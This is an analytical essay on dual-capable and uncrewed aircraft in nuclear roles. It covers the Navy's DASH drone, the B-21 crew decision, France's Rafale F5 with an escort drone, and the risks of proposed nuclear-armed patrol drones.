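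The main version, the QH-50C, carried two Mk 44 torpedoes or one newer Mk 46 and could fly for just over two hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weird Nukes of Yesteryear* (2010) gives its range as about 35 miles, limited by the ship's radar, which the controller needed to track it. In December 1960, a drone with nobody aboard landed on a destroyer at sea, and deployment began in January 1963. The Navy eventually built or modified more than 200 ships to operate DASH.

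### Which nuclear weapon, and whether any ship carried it

Historians agree that the Navy planned a nuclear depth charge for DASH, which would have made the drone dual-capable, but they disagree about which one. The Gyrodyne foundation names the Mk 17, with a W44 warhead. The reference article *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* gives the same weapon a yield of 10 kilotons and lists it as an option on the QH-50D, an improved version delivered from 1966. (This Mk 17 is unrelated to the 21-ton American hydrogen bomb of the same name.) Air & Space Forces Magazine names the B57, with a yield of about five kilotons. Smithsonian magazine's *D.A.S.H. Goes to War* also names this weapon but calls it the Mk 57.

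The accounts that favor the Mk 17 are not independent. *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* lists the foundation's website among its main sources, and Naval Gazing, which names the W44, also draws on that site. The article that names the B57 comes from a history of the American arsenal by Norman Polmar and Robert S. Norris, who had no connection with the manufacturer. A Department of Energy declassification record confirms that the W44 was ASROC's warhead and that the military detonated one in the Swordfish test. This shows only that the warhead suited anti-submarine work. The evidence slightly favors the B57, though the Navy may have planned for one weapon and later for the other.

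Polmar and Norris write that no ship is known to have carried the nuclear depth charges for DASH. The foundation's *DASH Weapon System* says the Navy conceived the drone as a "single-shot weapon" that would be destroyed by its own nuclear blast. In this account, the Navy learned only after deployment how expensive it would be to secure the weapon aboard ship. It then dropped the nuclear role and declared the drone reusable.

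Parts of this explanation are hard to believe. The Navy was practicing landings on a destroyer in 1960, so well before deployment it must have intended to reuse the drone. The more extensively rebuilt destroyers also carried ASROC, whose nuclear version used the W44. Those with nuclear ASROC aboard already had to guard the same warhead, so DASH would have added little to the cost. The explanation is more plausible for destroyers that had DASH but no ASROC, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the QH-50D, which arrived three years after the first deployment, could still carry the Mk 17.

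Navy records might settle the matter, but the most detailed public one does not mention a nuclear role. It is a September 1970 letter from Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson to the Chief of Naval Operations, which the foundation reproduces in *How The Navy Failed DASH*. Anderson lists the program's problems and 17 further uses for the drone, and describes one flying over an underground nuclear test in Nevada in 1967 with a television camera. The omission is only weak evidence against a nuclear role, since Anderson was trying to save the program and had no reason to mention an abandoned or secret mission. The nuclear-armed DASH therefore belongs among planned systems, because although the drone was deployed, there is no good evidence that it ever carried a nuclear weapon at sea.

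There is also little evidence of how Moscow viewed DASH. American press coverage such as TIME's *Dash It All* described a drone with two homing torpedoes and did not mention nuclear weapons. If Soviet officers suspected a nuclear version, they could hardly have told it from the conventional one, because the same aircraft would have flown from the same deck. But they had the same difficulty with ASROC, so DASH would have added little to their uncertainty about whether an American destroyer's weapons were nuclear.

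### More than half the drones lost

Gyrodyne built about 740 operational drones. The foundation reports that, by the Navy's count, 411 of 746 had been lost as of June 1970, or 55 percent. Because the Navy was rebuilding its destroyers faster than planned, it rushed the drone's testing, and 27 crashed in the first two months of operations. Vibration was disrupting the altitude sensor, and in June 1963 the Navy grounded the drones for about a month.

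The foundation attributes the following breakdown of losses to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programs for Congress:

| Cause | Share of losses |
|---|---|
| Electronic failure, on the ship or the drone | 80% |
| Controller error | 10% |
| Enemy action over Vietnam | 5% |
| Airframe or engine failure | 5% |

Electronic failures were so damaging because the control system had no backups. Commands passed from the controller's console through a coder, a radio transmitter, a receiver, a decoder and an amplifier to the motors that moved the rotors, and a fault in any one component could make the drone crash into the sea.

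The drone also sent nothing back to its controllers. They had to infer what it was doing from its radar echo, which was faint, and the drone had no transponder to strengthen it. When the Navy fitted some drones with television cameras to direct naval gunfire off Vietnam, the pictures showed that a drone might still be obeying commands after its controller had lost track of it, so a working radio link was not enough to keep control.

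Anderson blamed the Navy's organization more than the machine. Controllers left the program for good after about two years, and they had no simulator for practicing emergencies. Surface officers operated the drones while aviators managed the money, and DASH had the lowest funding priority. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that destroyers sailing with aircraft carriers rarely flew their drones, partly because of electronic interference and partly to avoid losing them. Controllers therefore got less practice, which made losses more likely when the drones did fly.

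Japan's experience lends some support to Anderson. Its navy bought 17 of the drones, flew them until 1977 and reportedly lost three, a much smaller share than the Americans lost. We can't tell how much of the difference came from better upkeep and training without knowing how many hours the drones flew.

### Why the Navy gave it up

The case for DASH had rested on its cost per attack in wartime. A drone cost about $100,000 and an ASROC booster about $5,000, so a drone paid for itself if it survived 20 attacks. But drones also crashed in training. In 1968 the Navy lost one for every 80 hours of flight, according to Naval Gazing, or $1,250 an hour in lost aircraft alone.

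Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already told Congress in January 1967 that peacetime losses were higher than expected and performance was lower. The foundation instead blames the Vietnam War, which took money from other programs and involved no anti-submarine combat. This may explain the timing, but the foundation exists to preserve the company's history, and its own loss figures are enough to explain why the Navy lost patience.

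Sonar problems also hurt the program. The AN/SQS-26 took much longer to develop than the Navy had expected, and many DASH destroyers never received it, so they could not detect submarines at the ranges that had justified the drone. GAO examined both programs at the request of Congressman Sidney Yates. *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (1970) and its companion report, *Adverse Effects of Producing the AN/SQS-26 Surface Ship Sonar System*, both concerned the practice of starting production before development and testing were complete.

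The Navy ended DASH operations in the winter of 1970–71 and replaced the drone with a crewed helicopter, the SH-2 Seasprite. A curator at the National Air and Space Museum told Smithsonian magazine that naval aviators had long regarded the drone as an intrusion on their territory, but there was also a technical argument for the change. As sonar ranges grew, a destroyer's fix on a distant submarine became too imprecise for an attack, and the aircraft had to find the target again itself. The Seasprite could do more of this searching than the drone, and it also carried a radar for finding surface ships.

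### What the losses would have meant with a nuclear weapon aboard

At one loss per 80 hours, a two-hour flight had about a one-in-forty chance of ending with the drone in the sea. The Navy would not have flown nuclear depth charges in training, so the risk of losing one would have arisen mainly in wartime, on short flights close to the ship. A drone on continuous patrol with the same loss rate would last a little over three days on average, so reliability matters much more for the patrol drones that some analysts now discuss.

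Because a depth charge is built to explode underwater, safety after a crash at sea would have depended on the weapon being unarmed. The arming command traveled over the same radio link, and through the same fault-prone electronics, as the steering commands. The published loss figures count crashed drones and do not show whether any drone released a weapon by mistake. Another ship could also take control of a DASH in flight, which was useful if the first ship lost contact but meant that custody of a weapon could pass between crews by radio. The published accounts describe a single controller operating both the arming and release switches, and do not specify what codes or second person a nuclear version would have required.

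Crews have not always prevented such accidents either. In May 1957 a B-36 hit turbulence as it approached an airfield in New Mexico, and its hydrogen bomb fell through the bomb-bay doors. The bomb's conventional explosive went off and left a crater 25 feet across, but there was no nuclear explosion because the plutonium capsule was carried separately in the aircraft. Polmar and Norris count this among 32 confirmed American nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. Keeping the capsule separate would have been harder on a small drone with nobody aboard to insert it.

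## Why the B-21 bomber and the Rafale keep crews for nuclear missions

The B-21 Raider, the US Air Force's new stealth bomber, can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. The Pentagon originally asked for an aircraft that could fly with or without a crew, but in July 2026 the Air Force announced that two pilots would fly it. France is also keeping a crew in the Rafale, the fighter that carries its air-launched nuclear missile, but plans to send a separate uncrewed aircraft with it. Both choices affect what an opponent can infer from an uncrewed aircraft.

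### From an optional crew to two pilots

The Air Force started the B-21 program in 2010 as the Long Range Strike Bomber. Horowitz and colleagues cite a January 2011 statement by Robert Gates, then defense secretary, for the idea that the aircraft would be "optionally manned". The firmest evidence for this is a September 8, 2015 audit by the Defense Department's Inspector General. Most of the released copy is blacked out, but TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* quotes one of the few legible requirements: "Capable of manned and unmanned operations". In a memo attached to the audit, the Office of the Secretary of Defense directs the Air Force to develop a bomber that can do both.

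Neither passage settles whether the bomber might carry nuclear weapons without a crew. Horowitz and colleagues quote the *RPA Vector*, the Air Force's plan for remotely piloted aircraft from 2013 to 2038, as saying that nuclear strike by such aircraft "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed". Even then, according to the plan, the Air Force might not consider it, so the objection was only partly technical.

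Preference was the other reason for keeping a crew. In 2016 General Robin Rand, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bomber force, said the Air Force planned to fly the B-21 with a crew. He liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for a bomber with a nuclear mission. That phrase often includes remote operators who control or approve what a machine does, but Rand meant people in the aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues concluded from such statements that the Air Force was very unlikely to operate the B-21 remotely with nuclear weapons aboard.

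The next dispute was about who should fill the two cockpit seats. In a memo dated August 15, 2025, General Thomas Bussiere, one of Rand's successors, proposed one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist who runs the sensors and weapons. He argued that the B-21's missions would demand skills well beyond flying, such as electronic warfare and replanning an attack in midair. The memo went to the Air Force's leaders and to the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations. TWZ saw a safety problem, because a B-2 bomber has two pilots so that one can sleep during flights that can last more than a day. It inferred that the B-21 must already be highly automated if one pilot was enough.

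Bussiere retired, and in January 2026 the new commander, General Stephen Davis, said nobody had made a final decision. He said the Air Force had held the same debate over the B-2 and chosen two pilots partly because the aircraft was so expensive and there would be so few of them. On July 9 the Air Force chose two pilots again, according to *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026). It will retrain some weapon systems officers as pilots to keep their combat experience. The Air Force does not appear to have changed the decision since.

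The official reasons had little to do with nuclear control. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* attributes the choice to the bomber's "mission profile" and the need to retain experienced officers. It mentions neither nuclear weapons nor uncrewed flight. Both options put two people in the aircraft, so the decision did not formally cancel the older requirement.

| | Crew | Uncrewed flight | Nuclear role |
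|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Able to fly with a crew | Able to fly without one | Nuclear-capable |
| Built | Test aircraft that pilots fly | No public evidence of a working uncrewed mode | Still awaiting service, with certification to follow |
| Announced | Two pilots | No date or mission | Nuclear and conventional strike |

Uncrewed flight is the B-21 requirement furthest from being met. Just before the Air Force unveiled the bomber in 2022, a source with direct knowledge of the program told reporters that developers were keeping the option of adding a pilotless mode, which suggests the first aircraft did not have one. In late 2025, TWZ called fully uncrewed operations "very aspirational". The bomber itself is much further along. The Air Force plans to base the first operational B-21s at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027 and to buy at least 100.

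### What nuclear certification covers

Even a bomber that can physically carry a nuclear weapon needs nuclear certification from the Air Force before it is allowed to do so. Early in the B-21 program, Air Force leaders said that the first version would only have provision for adding nuclear equipment later, but a spokesman then told Air Force Magazine that it would be "nuclear-capable on day one", with all the necessary wiring, piping and structure. The Air Force would certify it within two years, while the bomber went through conventional testing.

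The magazine lists what the Air Force has to demonstrate:

- The aircraft works and can carry a nuclear payload.
- Certified technicians are available to load and handle the weapons.
- The bomber's base has proper facilities for storing and handling them.

Certification therefore applies to an organization as well as a machine. If a certified B-21 landed at an ordinary airfield, nobody there would be qualified to load a nuclear weapon, and there would be nowhere suitable to keep one. The Pentagon also continuously checks the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons.

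When the spokesman gave the two-year figure, the Air Force expected the bomber to be ready for duty in 2024 and available for nuclear missions as early as 2026. If the same interval followed fielding in 2027, the nuclear role would begin by about 2029, though certification could take less time or more.

Until then, the first squadron would fly bombers that had nuclear wiring but no nuclear mission. An opponent could easily assume they had one, because the United States has described the B-21 as a nuclear bomber for years and certification would not change the aircraft's appearance. The B-29s sent to Europe in 1948 created a similar uncertainty.

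Certifying the B-21 to carry nuclear weapons without a crew would be a larger task. The evidence would presumably have to cover the ground control station, its operators, the radio links and the software that would fly the aircraft if those links failed. The *RPA Vector* treated these safeguards as missing. A B-21 could gain an uncrewed mode for conventional missions years before anyone certified that mode for nuclear ones, if anyone ever did.

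### Would an empty cockpit mean no nuclear weapon?

The Air Force could combine the old requirement and Rand's preference in a rule that the B-21 must have a crew on nuclear missions but may fly without one on conventional missions. It has not announced such a rule.

Flying the B-21 without a crew would have advantages. If a crewed bomber went down deep in enemy territory, rescuers might be unable to reach the crew or might be shot down themselves. TWZ adds that uncrewed flights could spare crews some of the strain of long missions and move bombers between bases when no pilots were free. But the Air Force would be sending an expensive aircraft full of secret technology into danger with nobody aboard to deal with a fault.

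If the United States strictly kept its rule against flying nuclear weapons on uncrewed B-21s, an opponent who knew that a B-21 had no crew could rule out a nuclear attack by that aircraft. This would prevent some false alarms. A crewed B-21 could still be carrying either nuclear or conventional weapons, and it would look more suspicious than before because some non-nuclear flights would no longer have crews.

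The size of this effect depends on how often the Air Force used the uncrewed mode. Let *p* be the share of all B-21 flights that carry nuclear weapons, and *u* the share of conventional flights that have no crew. The probability that a given crewed flight is nuclear-armed is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)).

If one bomber flight in 20 is nuclear-armed during a crisis and every bomber has a crew, each flight has a 5 percent chance of carrying nuclear weapons. If 80 percent of conventional flights have no crew, the chance for each crewed flight rises to about 21 percent, and at 95 percent it rises to about 51 percent. The number of nuclear weapons in the air is the same in all three cases. In peacetime the problem hardly arises, because the United States keeps nuclear weapons off flying aircraft and the share of flights that are nuclear-armed is close to zero. In a crisis, requiring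 crews for nuclear missions would reassure an opponent about uncrewed bombers but draw attention to crewed ones.

#### Could an opponent see it?

The signal works only if an opponent can tell whether anyone is aboard. A radar echo does not show this, and the B-21's stealth is meant to prevent even a clear echo. An observer near the base might see pilots climb in, but they could board inside a hangar. The observer would also have to link that aircraft to one that appeared near a border many hours later.

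Radio traffic might be a better clue, since a remotely controlled aircraft exchanges signals with its operators, but a stealth bomber on a dangerous mission would transmit as little as possible with or without a crew. One that could navigate autonomously might stay silent for hours. The opponent would therefore mostly depend on being told that the aircraft had no crew. The United States could instead simply say that the aircraft was carrying conventional weapons, and the absence of a crew would matter only if it made that statement easier to believe.

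#### Could an opponent trust it?

The lack of a crew might make a government's claim that an aircraft carries no nuclear weapons somewhat easier to believe. A government that fears losing control of a nuclear weapon will be reluctant to put one on an uncrewed aircraft, so cheating would be risky. With a drone as unreliable as the Navy's DASH helicopter, the risk would be large and the lack of a crew would be fairly convincing evidence. That evidence weakens as uncrewed aircraft become more dependable, because cheating becomes less risky.

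The more an opponent's air-defense crews trusted that uncrewed bombers were conventional, the more tempting it would be to use one for a surprise nuclear attack. The opponent would know this. Suppose it believes that a tenth of nuclear-armed flights might have no crew. If one flight in 20 is nuclear-armed and 80 percent of conventional flights are uncrewed, the probability that an uncrewed bomber is nuclear-armed is still under 1 percent. But in a crisis, when that trust would be most needed, the opponent might come to believe that half of all flights are nuclear-armed and that half of those have no crew. The probability would then rise to about 38 percent.

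Several events could weaken the assumption that no government would risk putting nuclear weapons on an uncrewed bomber. The U.S. Air Force might test the B-21's uncrewed mode with a dummy nuclear weapon, or certify that mode as a precaution without intending to use it. Another country might also arm an uncrewed bomber with nuclear weapons. In 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field such an aircraft in the 2040s, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Governments' pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions would do little to preserve the assumption, because a person on the ground could give the order to an uncrewed aircraft.

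A physical difference would be more convincing than a rule. The Air Force could build some B-21s without nuclear wiring and fly only those without crews. The reassurance would come from the missing wiring, which inspectors might be able to verify, and the empty cockpit would add little. However, the Air Force would lose some of the flexibility of a single dual-capable fleet.

For now, the two-pilot decision avoids these problems by giving up the possible benefit. Every operational B-21 should have a crew, so opponents won't be able to tell from the presence of people aboard whether it carries nuclear or conventional weapons, just as they can't with the B-2.

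### How France's nuclear raid works

France divides the roles by aircraft type. The crewed Rafale carries the nuclear missile, while the planned drone has a supporting role in every official description so far.

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2023) records a closed-door hearing at which General Stéphane Mille, then chief of the air force, listed the French force's strengths as permanence, quick reaction, visibility and reversibility. Visibility means that other countries can see the bases prepare and the aircraft take off, a warning France cannot give in the same way with its missile submarines, which are meant to stay hidden. Reversibility means that the president can call the aircraft back by radio if the enemy returns to a more "reasonable" position.

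General Jérôme Bellanger, then commander of the nuclear air force, compared a raid to a three-stage rocket. Tankers and radar aircraft accompany the Rafales close to the enemy's borders. The Rafales then break through the air defenses to reach their firing point, and the missile covers the remaining distance to the target. The force had about fifty two-seat Rafales at Saint-Dizier, in northeastern France. Its missile, the ASMPA, had succeeded in all 24 evaluation firings.

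France rehearses the whole raid four times a year in an exercise called Poker. Dozens of fighters and tankers gather at night off the tip of Brittany, follow the Atlantic coast and the Pyrenees toward Corsica, and refuel twice on the way. The fighters then descend and fly fast and very low toward the Massif Central, where other aircraft and ground-based missile units try to stop them. After a simulated launch, the fighters refuel again and go home.

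The aircraft carry no nuclear warheads in these exercises. At other points in the cycle, ground crews take real weapons out of storage and attach them to the aircraft, then remove them before takeoff. Bellanger said that hundreds of rival powers' satellites pass over France on Poker nights while foreign ships listen offshore. France considers this attention useful because it wants potential enemies to know that the raid can succeed.

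The same aircraft and crews also fight conventional wars. Rafales from the nuclear force have served in the Sahel and the Middle East and took part in Operation Hamilton, the strike on Syrian chemical weapons facilities in April 2018. In 2023 the nuclear force supplied about half of all French Rafale crews. An observer who sees a Rafale from Saint-Dizier therefore learns little about its mission. Someone close enough to identify a missile under the aircraft would have a better clue than any visible on a bomber with an internal weapons bay.

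### The Rafale F5 and its new missile

France plans to keep this arrangement with a heavily modernized Rafale, the F5, and a new nuclear missile, the ASN4G. *France Begins Work on ASN4G Hypersonic Nuclear Missile* (Satam, 2026) reports that the government told the missile maker MBDA to go ahead with development in June 2026. The missile is due in service by 2035 and will be able to maneuver and fly at hypersonic speed, more than five times the speed of sound. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2024), Bellanger, by then chief of the air force, told another hearing that the change was comparable to the earlier move from nuclear bombs to cruise missiles. He also said that the F5 would be introduced in 2033 and fully operational in 2035.

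The F5 will be dual-capable like its predecessors. It will have a new radar, new electronic warfare equipment and conventional weapons for overwhelming air defenses. Janes reports that two nuclear squadrons of F5s will operate from Luxeuil, a base in eastern France that lost its nuclear role in 2011.

France sped up work on the Rafale F5 in 2026 after its plan to build a new crewed fighter with Germany and Spain collapsed, which made the F5 more important, according to Newdick (2026) in *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*. In September the French procurement agency awarded the first contracts to prepare for production, and full development was due to start late in the year, according to Boero (2026) in *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français*. The agency's test center has since received a Rafale fitted out to test the F5's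 equipment and weapons, as Boero (2026) describes in *L'armée française vient de recevoir un Rafale pas comme les autres*. The F5 and the ASN4G are both still planned.

### What officials say the drone would do

The drone is less certain than either. Its technical predecessor is the nEUROn, a stealthy experimental aircraft from Dassault and partners in several European countries. It first flew in 2012 and had made more than 170 flights by late 2024. In November 2023 the defense ministry told a member of parliament that an operational successor would act as a remote sensor and weapon carrier for the F5. The reply, published as the Assemblée nationale's *Développement du Rafale de guerre électronique*, described the drone as a future cornerstone of attacks on modern air defenses.

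Defense Minister Sébastien Lecornu launched the program on October 8, 2024, at Saint-Dizier, during the sixtieth anniversary of the nuclear air force. The Ministère des Armées' *Rafale standard F5* (2024) lists the drone's tasks as "first entry" into defended airspace, air combat, attacks on surface targets and the suppression of air defenses. It does not mention nuclear raids, although the setting of the launch suggested the drone would join them. The release assigns the ASN4G to the Rafale and says the drone will carry a wide range of payloads, but it does not name a nuclear one.

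Dassault's announcement compared the Rafale and its drone to the Mirage IV, France's first nuclear bomber. TWZ's *Stealthy Uncrewed Combat Air Vehicle To Work Alongside Future French Rafale Fighters* (2024) suggests that the company may have meant that the drone would clear the way for nuclear strikes, or may only have been paying tribute to the event's hosts.

Bellanger came closer to an answer eight days after the launch. Asked about funding, he described a single development, an F5 that would carry the ASN4G and be accompanied by a drone. He also said the drone would help the F5 get through enemy defenses, but that the F5 could do so without it. Getting through defenses is the Rafale's role in a nuclear raid, so the drone would be useful there. However, this is an inference from the drone's general purpose, and French officials have not publicly described a nuclear raid that includes it.

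The revised military spending plan no longer mentioned the nEUROn. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2026), General Bellanger told the defense committee in April 2026 that the choice between a large stealth drone and some other kind was "not settled". He wanted reusable aircraft that cost less than a fighter and could open a gap in enemy air defenses. Cheaper drones would help by jamming, deceiving and swamping those defenses. Trials were to take place before 2028.

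The crew of a Rafale or a more distant command post might control the drones. Dassault Aviation's *Evolve and innovate* promises autonomous control "with man-in-the-loop", which is almost Rand's phrase, except that here the person is in another aircraft. France would accept remote supervision for an uncrewed aircraft with conventional weapons while keeping people aboard the Rafale that carries the nuclear missile.

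An opponent could tell a Rafale from a flying-wing drone far more easily than a crewed B-21 from an uncrewed one. But the French drone would carry its weapons inside, so the opponent could not see whether any were nuclear. The opponent would have to rely on France's descriptions of the program and on the absence of any known nuclear weapon designed for the drone.

### When an escort looks like the start of a nuclear raid

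Conventional escorts are already part of France's nuclear plans. In the Poker nuclear exercises, fighters, radar aircraft and special forces help clear the way for the strike aircraft, and the exercise in early 2026 used about forty aircraft. Bellanger credits Poker with making Operation Hamilton possible, because the crews had practiced long raids so often. A conventional French raid may therefore look much like a nuclear one. American strikes pose a similar difficulty because the B-2s that bombed Iran's nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer needed support from dozens of fighters, tankers and other aircraft.

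A drone escort would make it harder for an adversary to tell a conventional attack from the prelude to a nuclear strike. If France were at war with Russia and French drones began destroying radars along one route, Russian commanders might see the start of a conventional air campaign or an effort to open a path for the ASN4G nuclear missile. Identifying the drones' weapons would not tell them which, because the weapons would be conventional in either case.

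How much an observer could learn from seeing the drones would depend on how France normally used them. If they accompanied every demanding raid, seeing them would give an observer little information about the Rafales' weapons. If France had only a few and sent them on every nuclear raid but only one conventional raid in ten, seeing them would multiply the odds of a nuclear attack by ten, raising a 1 percent probability to about 9 percent. Bellanger wants the escort drones to be reusable and cheaper than a fighter. That would make it easier for France to use them often, which would make observers less likely to mistake a conventional raid for a nuclear one.

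If Rafales often flew conventional missions with drones, an opponent might mistake a nuclear raid for another conventional one. The takeoff alone would then be a weaker nuclear warning, though France could compensate with a public statement or open preparations at its nuclear bases.

The drones could also make recall less useful. The president can turn the Rafales back at any time before they fire, but drones sent ahead to open a gap may already have attacked by then. The opponent might retaliate even after the Rafales had turned around. Crewed escorts create the same problem, though drones might make it worse because a government may be more willing to send aircraft in early when no pilots are at risk. France could hold the drones back until the president confirmed the order, but they would then have less time to open the gap before the Rafales arrived.

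## The proposed nuclear-armed patrol drone

A nuclear-armed patrol drone would carry a nuclear weapon and stay in the air for days while its government decided whether to attack. No country has publicly fielded such an aircraft, and there is little evidence that any government is building one. The drone that France plans would escort the aircraft carrying the nuclear missile rather than carry the missile itself.

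The proposed drone would take off before anyone had found a target, whereas the DASH helicopter took off afterward. It would also normally return, unlike the Brass Ring bomber.

In their 2019 study, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that some governments might see strategic benefits in such drones, but that the risk of accidents and miscalculation was serious. They expected the United States to avoid the idea because of the country's strong emphasis on nuclear surety, and warned that other countries might be less reluctant.

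### What a government might gain

A drone can stay in the air much longer than a crew can. Horowitz and colleagues give 40 hours as the longest mission B-2 pilots had flown, and say uncrewed aircraft had already made 80-hour flights. If the patrol area is five hours from base each way, a 40-hour flight leaves 30 hours on patrol and an 80-hour flight leaves 70, which is more than twice as long. Keeping one aircraft in place for a week would take between five and six 40-hour flights, or between two and three 80-hour flights.

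A drone refueled in the air could stay up until it ran short of engine oil or something broke. The study cites a 64-day record for a refuelable aircraft, which dates from 1958 and belongs to a Cessna 172, a light aircraft with people aboard. That record shows how long an engine can run but is weak evidence about drones. The 80-hour flight is also weak evidence, because it was made by Orion, a slow propeller-driven drone that has little in common with a stealth bomber.

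Endurance could also protect a nuclear force. An enemy can't destroy an airborne drone by bombing its base, and Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 showed how vulnerable parked bombers are. A government that always had some nuclear weapons in the air would have less reason to fear a disarming first strike, and so less reason to use its weapons early in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues expect that the countries most worried about their ability to retaliate will accept the most risk from automation. The most likely buyer would therefore be a nuclear state that doubts its other nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

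Long patrols would give leaders another way to warn an opponent, by keeping nuclear drones near a crisis for days and bringing them home if the opponent backed down. As with any dual-capable aircraft, the opponent might not realize that the drones were carrying nuclear weapons. It might also take an uncrewed patrol less seriously than a crewed one because the sender is risking no lives, or find it more alarming because nobody is aboard to prevent a mistake, and no historical case shows which reaction is more likely.

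A drone that waits close to its target can also strike sooner. At 800 kilometers an hour, a bomber starting 8,000 kilometers away needs ten hours to arrive, while a drone circling 400 kilometers away needs half an hour. The drone's owner could feel safer because it is more confident of striking in time. But its neighbor loses nine and a half hours of warning, which could give it a reason to put its own forces on alert.

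The remaining attraction is cost, since less powerful nuclear states might see drones as a cheaper, longer-range alternative to crewed bombers. Horowitz and colleagues concede that cheaper aircraft would probably be easier to shoot down, which limits their value. Long endurance requires efficient wings and engines, while surviving near an enemy's air defenses requires stealth, which is expensive, so a poor country is unlikely to get all the advertised benefits in one aircraft.

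### Nobody aboard to take control

The main objection is that nobody aboard would have physical control of the weapon. A crew can notice that something is wrong, question an absurd instruction or divert to a safe airfield. In Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, a senior American defense official said that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to. The official was discussing the bomber that became the B-21, and did not expect drones to fly in the kind of defended airspace where a nuclear bomber might.

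A government could encrypt the radio link and program the drone to fly home if the link failed. Horowitz and colleagues warn that such measures cannot always guarantee control, citing the RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone lost in Iran in 2011.

Accounts of that loss differ. Horowitz and colleagues write that the drone crashed, leaving Iran with sensitive technology. According to Popular Science, Iran probably captured it by jamming its communications and feeding it false coordinates. If so, the jamming would have left the drone to navigate without its operators, and the false coordinates would have led it off course. An automatic return home does not protect against this method, because it relies on the same navigation.

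A nuclear drone could resist that trick by navigating without outside radio signals, as ballistic missiles do, but it could still break down. If the RQ-170 had carried a nuclear weapon, Iran could have recovered some or all of it, whichever account is right. Coded locks might have prevented Iran from setting the weapon off, but not from studying its design or extracting the nuclear material.

Long patrols also create more opportunities for accidents. If a government kept ten drones in the air all year, each carrying one nuclear weapon, they would fly a total of 87,600 hours. Even at one crash per 100,000 flight hours, the government should expect to lose a weapon about every 14 months. Crewed bombers with the same crash rate would do no better. The United States ended its routine nuclear patrols in 1968, after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland.

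#### Recall or isolation

Hacking is harder to guard against. As with any uncrewed platform, cutting the radio link to keep intruders out also prevents operators from recalling the drone, and it does not stop tampering on the ground.

The worst outcome Horowitz and colleagues consider is catalytic escalation, in which a third party takes over one state's drone and uses it to attack another, so that the two states go to war. They think this is less likely than an ordinary loss of control. The intruder would also have to defeat any locks on the weapon, though a hijacked drone could start a crisis just by flying toward a city.

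Designers could ease the trade-off between recall and security by giving the drone a receiver that accepts only an order to return and requiring a separate code to arm the weapon. An intruder who forged the order could then bring the drones home but could not use their weapons. That would still help an enemy planning a surprise attack, because one forged message might ground the aircraft that the other side was counting on to survive the attack.

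The automatic return home has a similar weakness. The drones are meant to survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate, but that strike would probably also hit the ground stations and radio links. Drones programmed to fly home when they lose contact would then turn around just when their government most needed them, and might have no base left to land at. To avoid this, the government would need communications that could survive a nuclear attack, or would have to let the drones do something else when they lose contact, even though returning home is the safest setting in peacetime.

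### Who has shown interest

The most direct evidence comes from Russia. In August 2012 Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, who commanded the country's long-range bombers, said that Russia could deploy a pilotless strategic bomber "around 2040-2050", according to RIA Novosti's *Russia could deploy unmanned bomber after 2040* (2012). In December 2019 another general, Sergey Kobylash, told a newspaper that Russia would have an uncrewed strategic bomber by 2040.

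Horowitz and colleagues describe the aircraft in the 2012 forecast as a nuclear bomber, a reasonable inference because Russia's existing strategic bombers have nuclear missions. But C4ISRNET's *Will Russia's nuclear armed bombers in 2040 be drones* (2020) points out that the 2019 announcement was not explicit about nuclear weapons. Russia could build an uncrewed bomber for conventional missions only. Neither general described long patrols.

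Forecasts so far ahead are also weak evidence of a plan. The 2012 report forecast that Russia's next bomber, the PAK DA, would enter service around 2025, but it did not.

North Korea has more recently shown interest in large combat drones, though not openly in nuclear ones. In October 2026 Kim Jong Un opened an exhibition that included "strategic" drones, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader attends drone technology exhibition* (2026). One exhibit was a tailless stealth combat drone, which Aviation Week's *North Korea Unveils Tailless Stealth UCAV At Exhibition* reported as a new design. *Highlights From North Korea's Drone-A-Palooza* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) calls the concept "very aspirational".

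"Strategic" can refer to nuclear weapons, but it can also describe a long-range surveillance aircraft. The Xinhua report mentions no nuclear role. An older report cited by Horowitz and colleagues suggested that North Korea might use drones to scatter radioactive material over South Korea. This would contaminate an area without a nuclear explosion, so the older report is not evidence of a nuclear-armed drone.

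### When a loitering drone has been launched

Acton's definition makes the launch of a patrol drone depend on an order that an opponent can't see. The events the opponent can see may have happened long before, or may look like part of an ordinary patrol.

| Event | What an opponent might see | Launched, by Acton's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff for patrol | A drone leaving its base | No |
| Order to attack | Nothing | Yes, as the drone heads for its target |
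| Turn toward the target | A change of course, like others on the patrol | Yes |
| Weapon leaves the drone | Perhaps a second, smaller radar echo | Yes |

An air-defense commander who treated takeoff as the start of an attack would raise the alarm at every patrol, but waiting until the drone released its weapon might leave only minutes to act. The commander could watch the drone's course after takeoff for signs of an attack, but a drone flying a racetrack pattern near a border points toward the other country once on every lap.

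Governments could make a hidden order to attack easier to detect by agreeing on a line that patrols would not cross. If the line were 1,600 kilometers from the other country's main targets, a drone flying at 800 kilometers an hour would need two hours to reach them after crossing it. A crossing could still be an accident, but routine patrols would no longer look like attacks. However, the owner would have to give up keeping the drone close to its target, which is one of the main reasons for wanting it.

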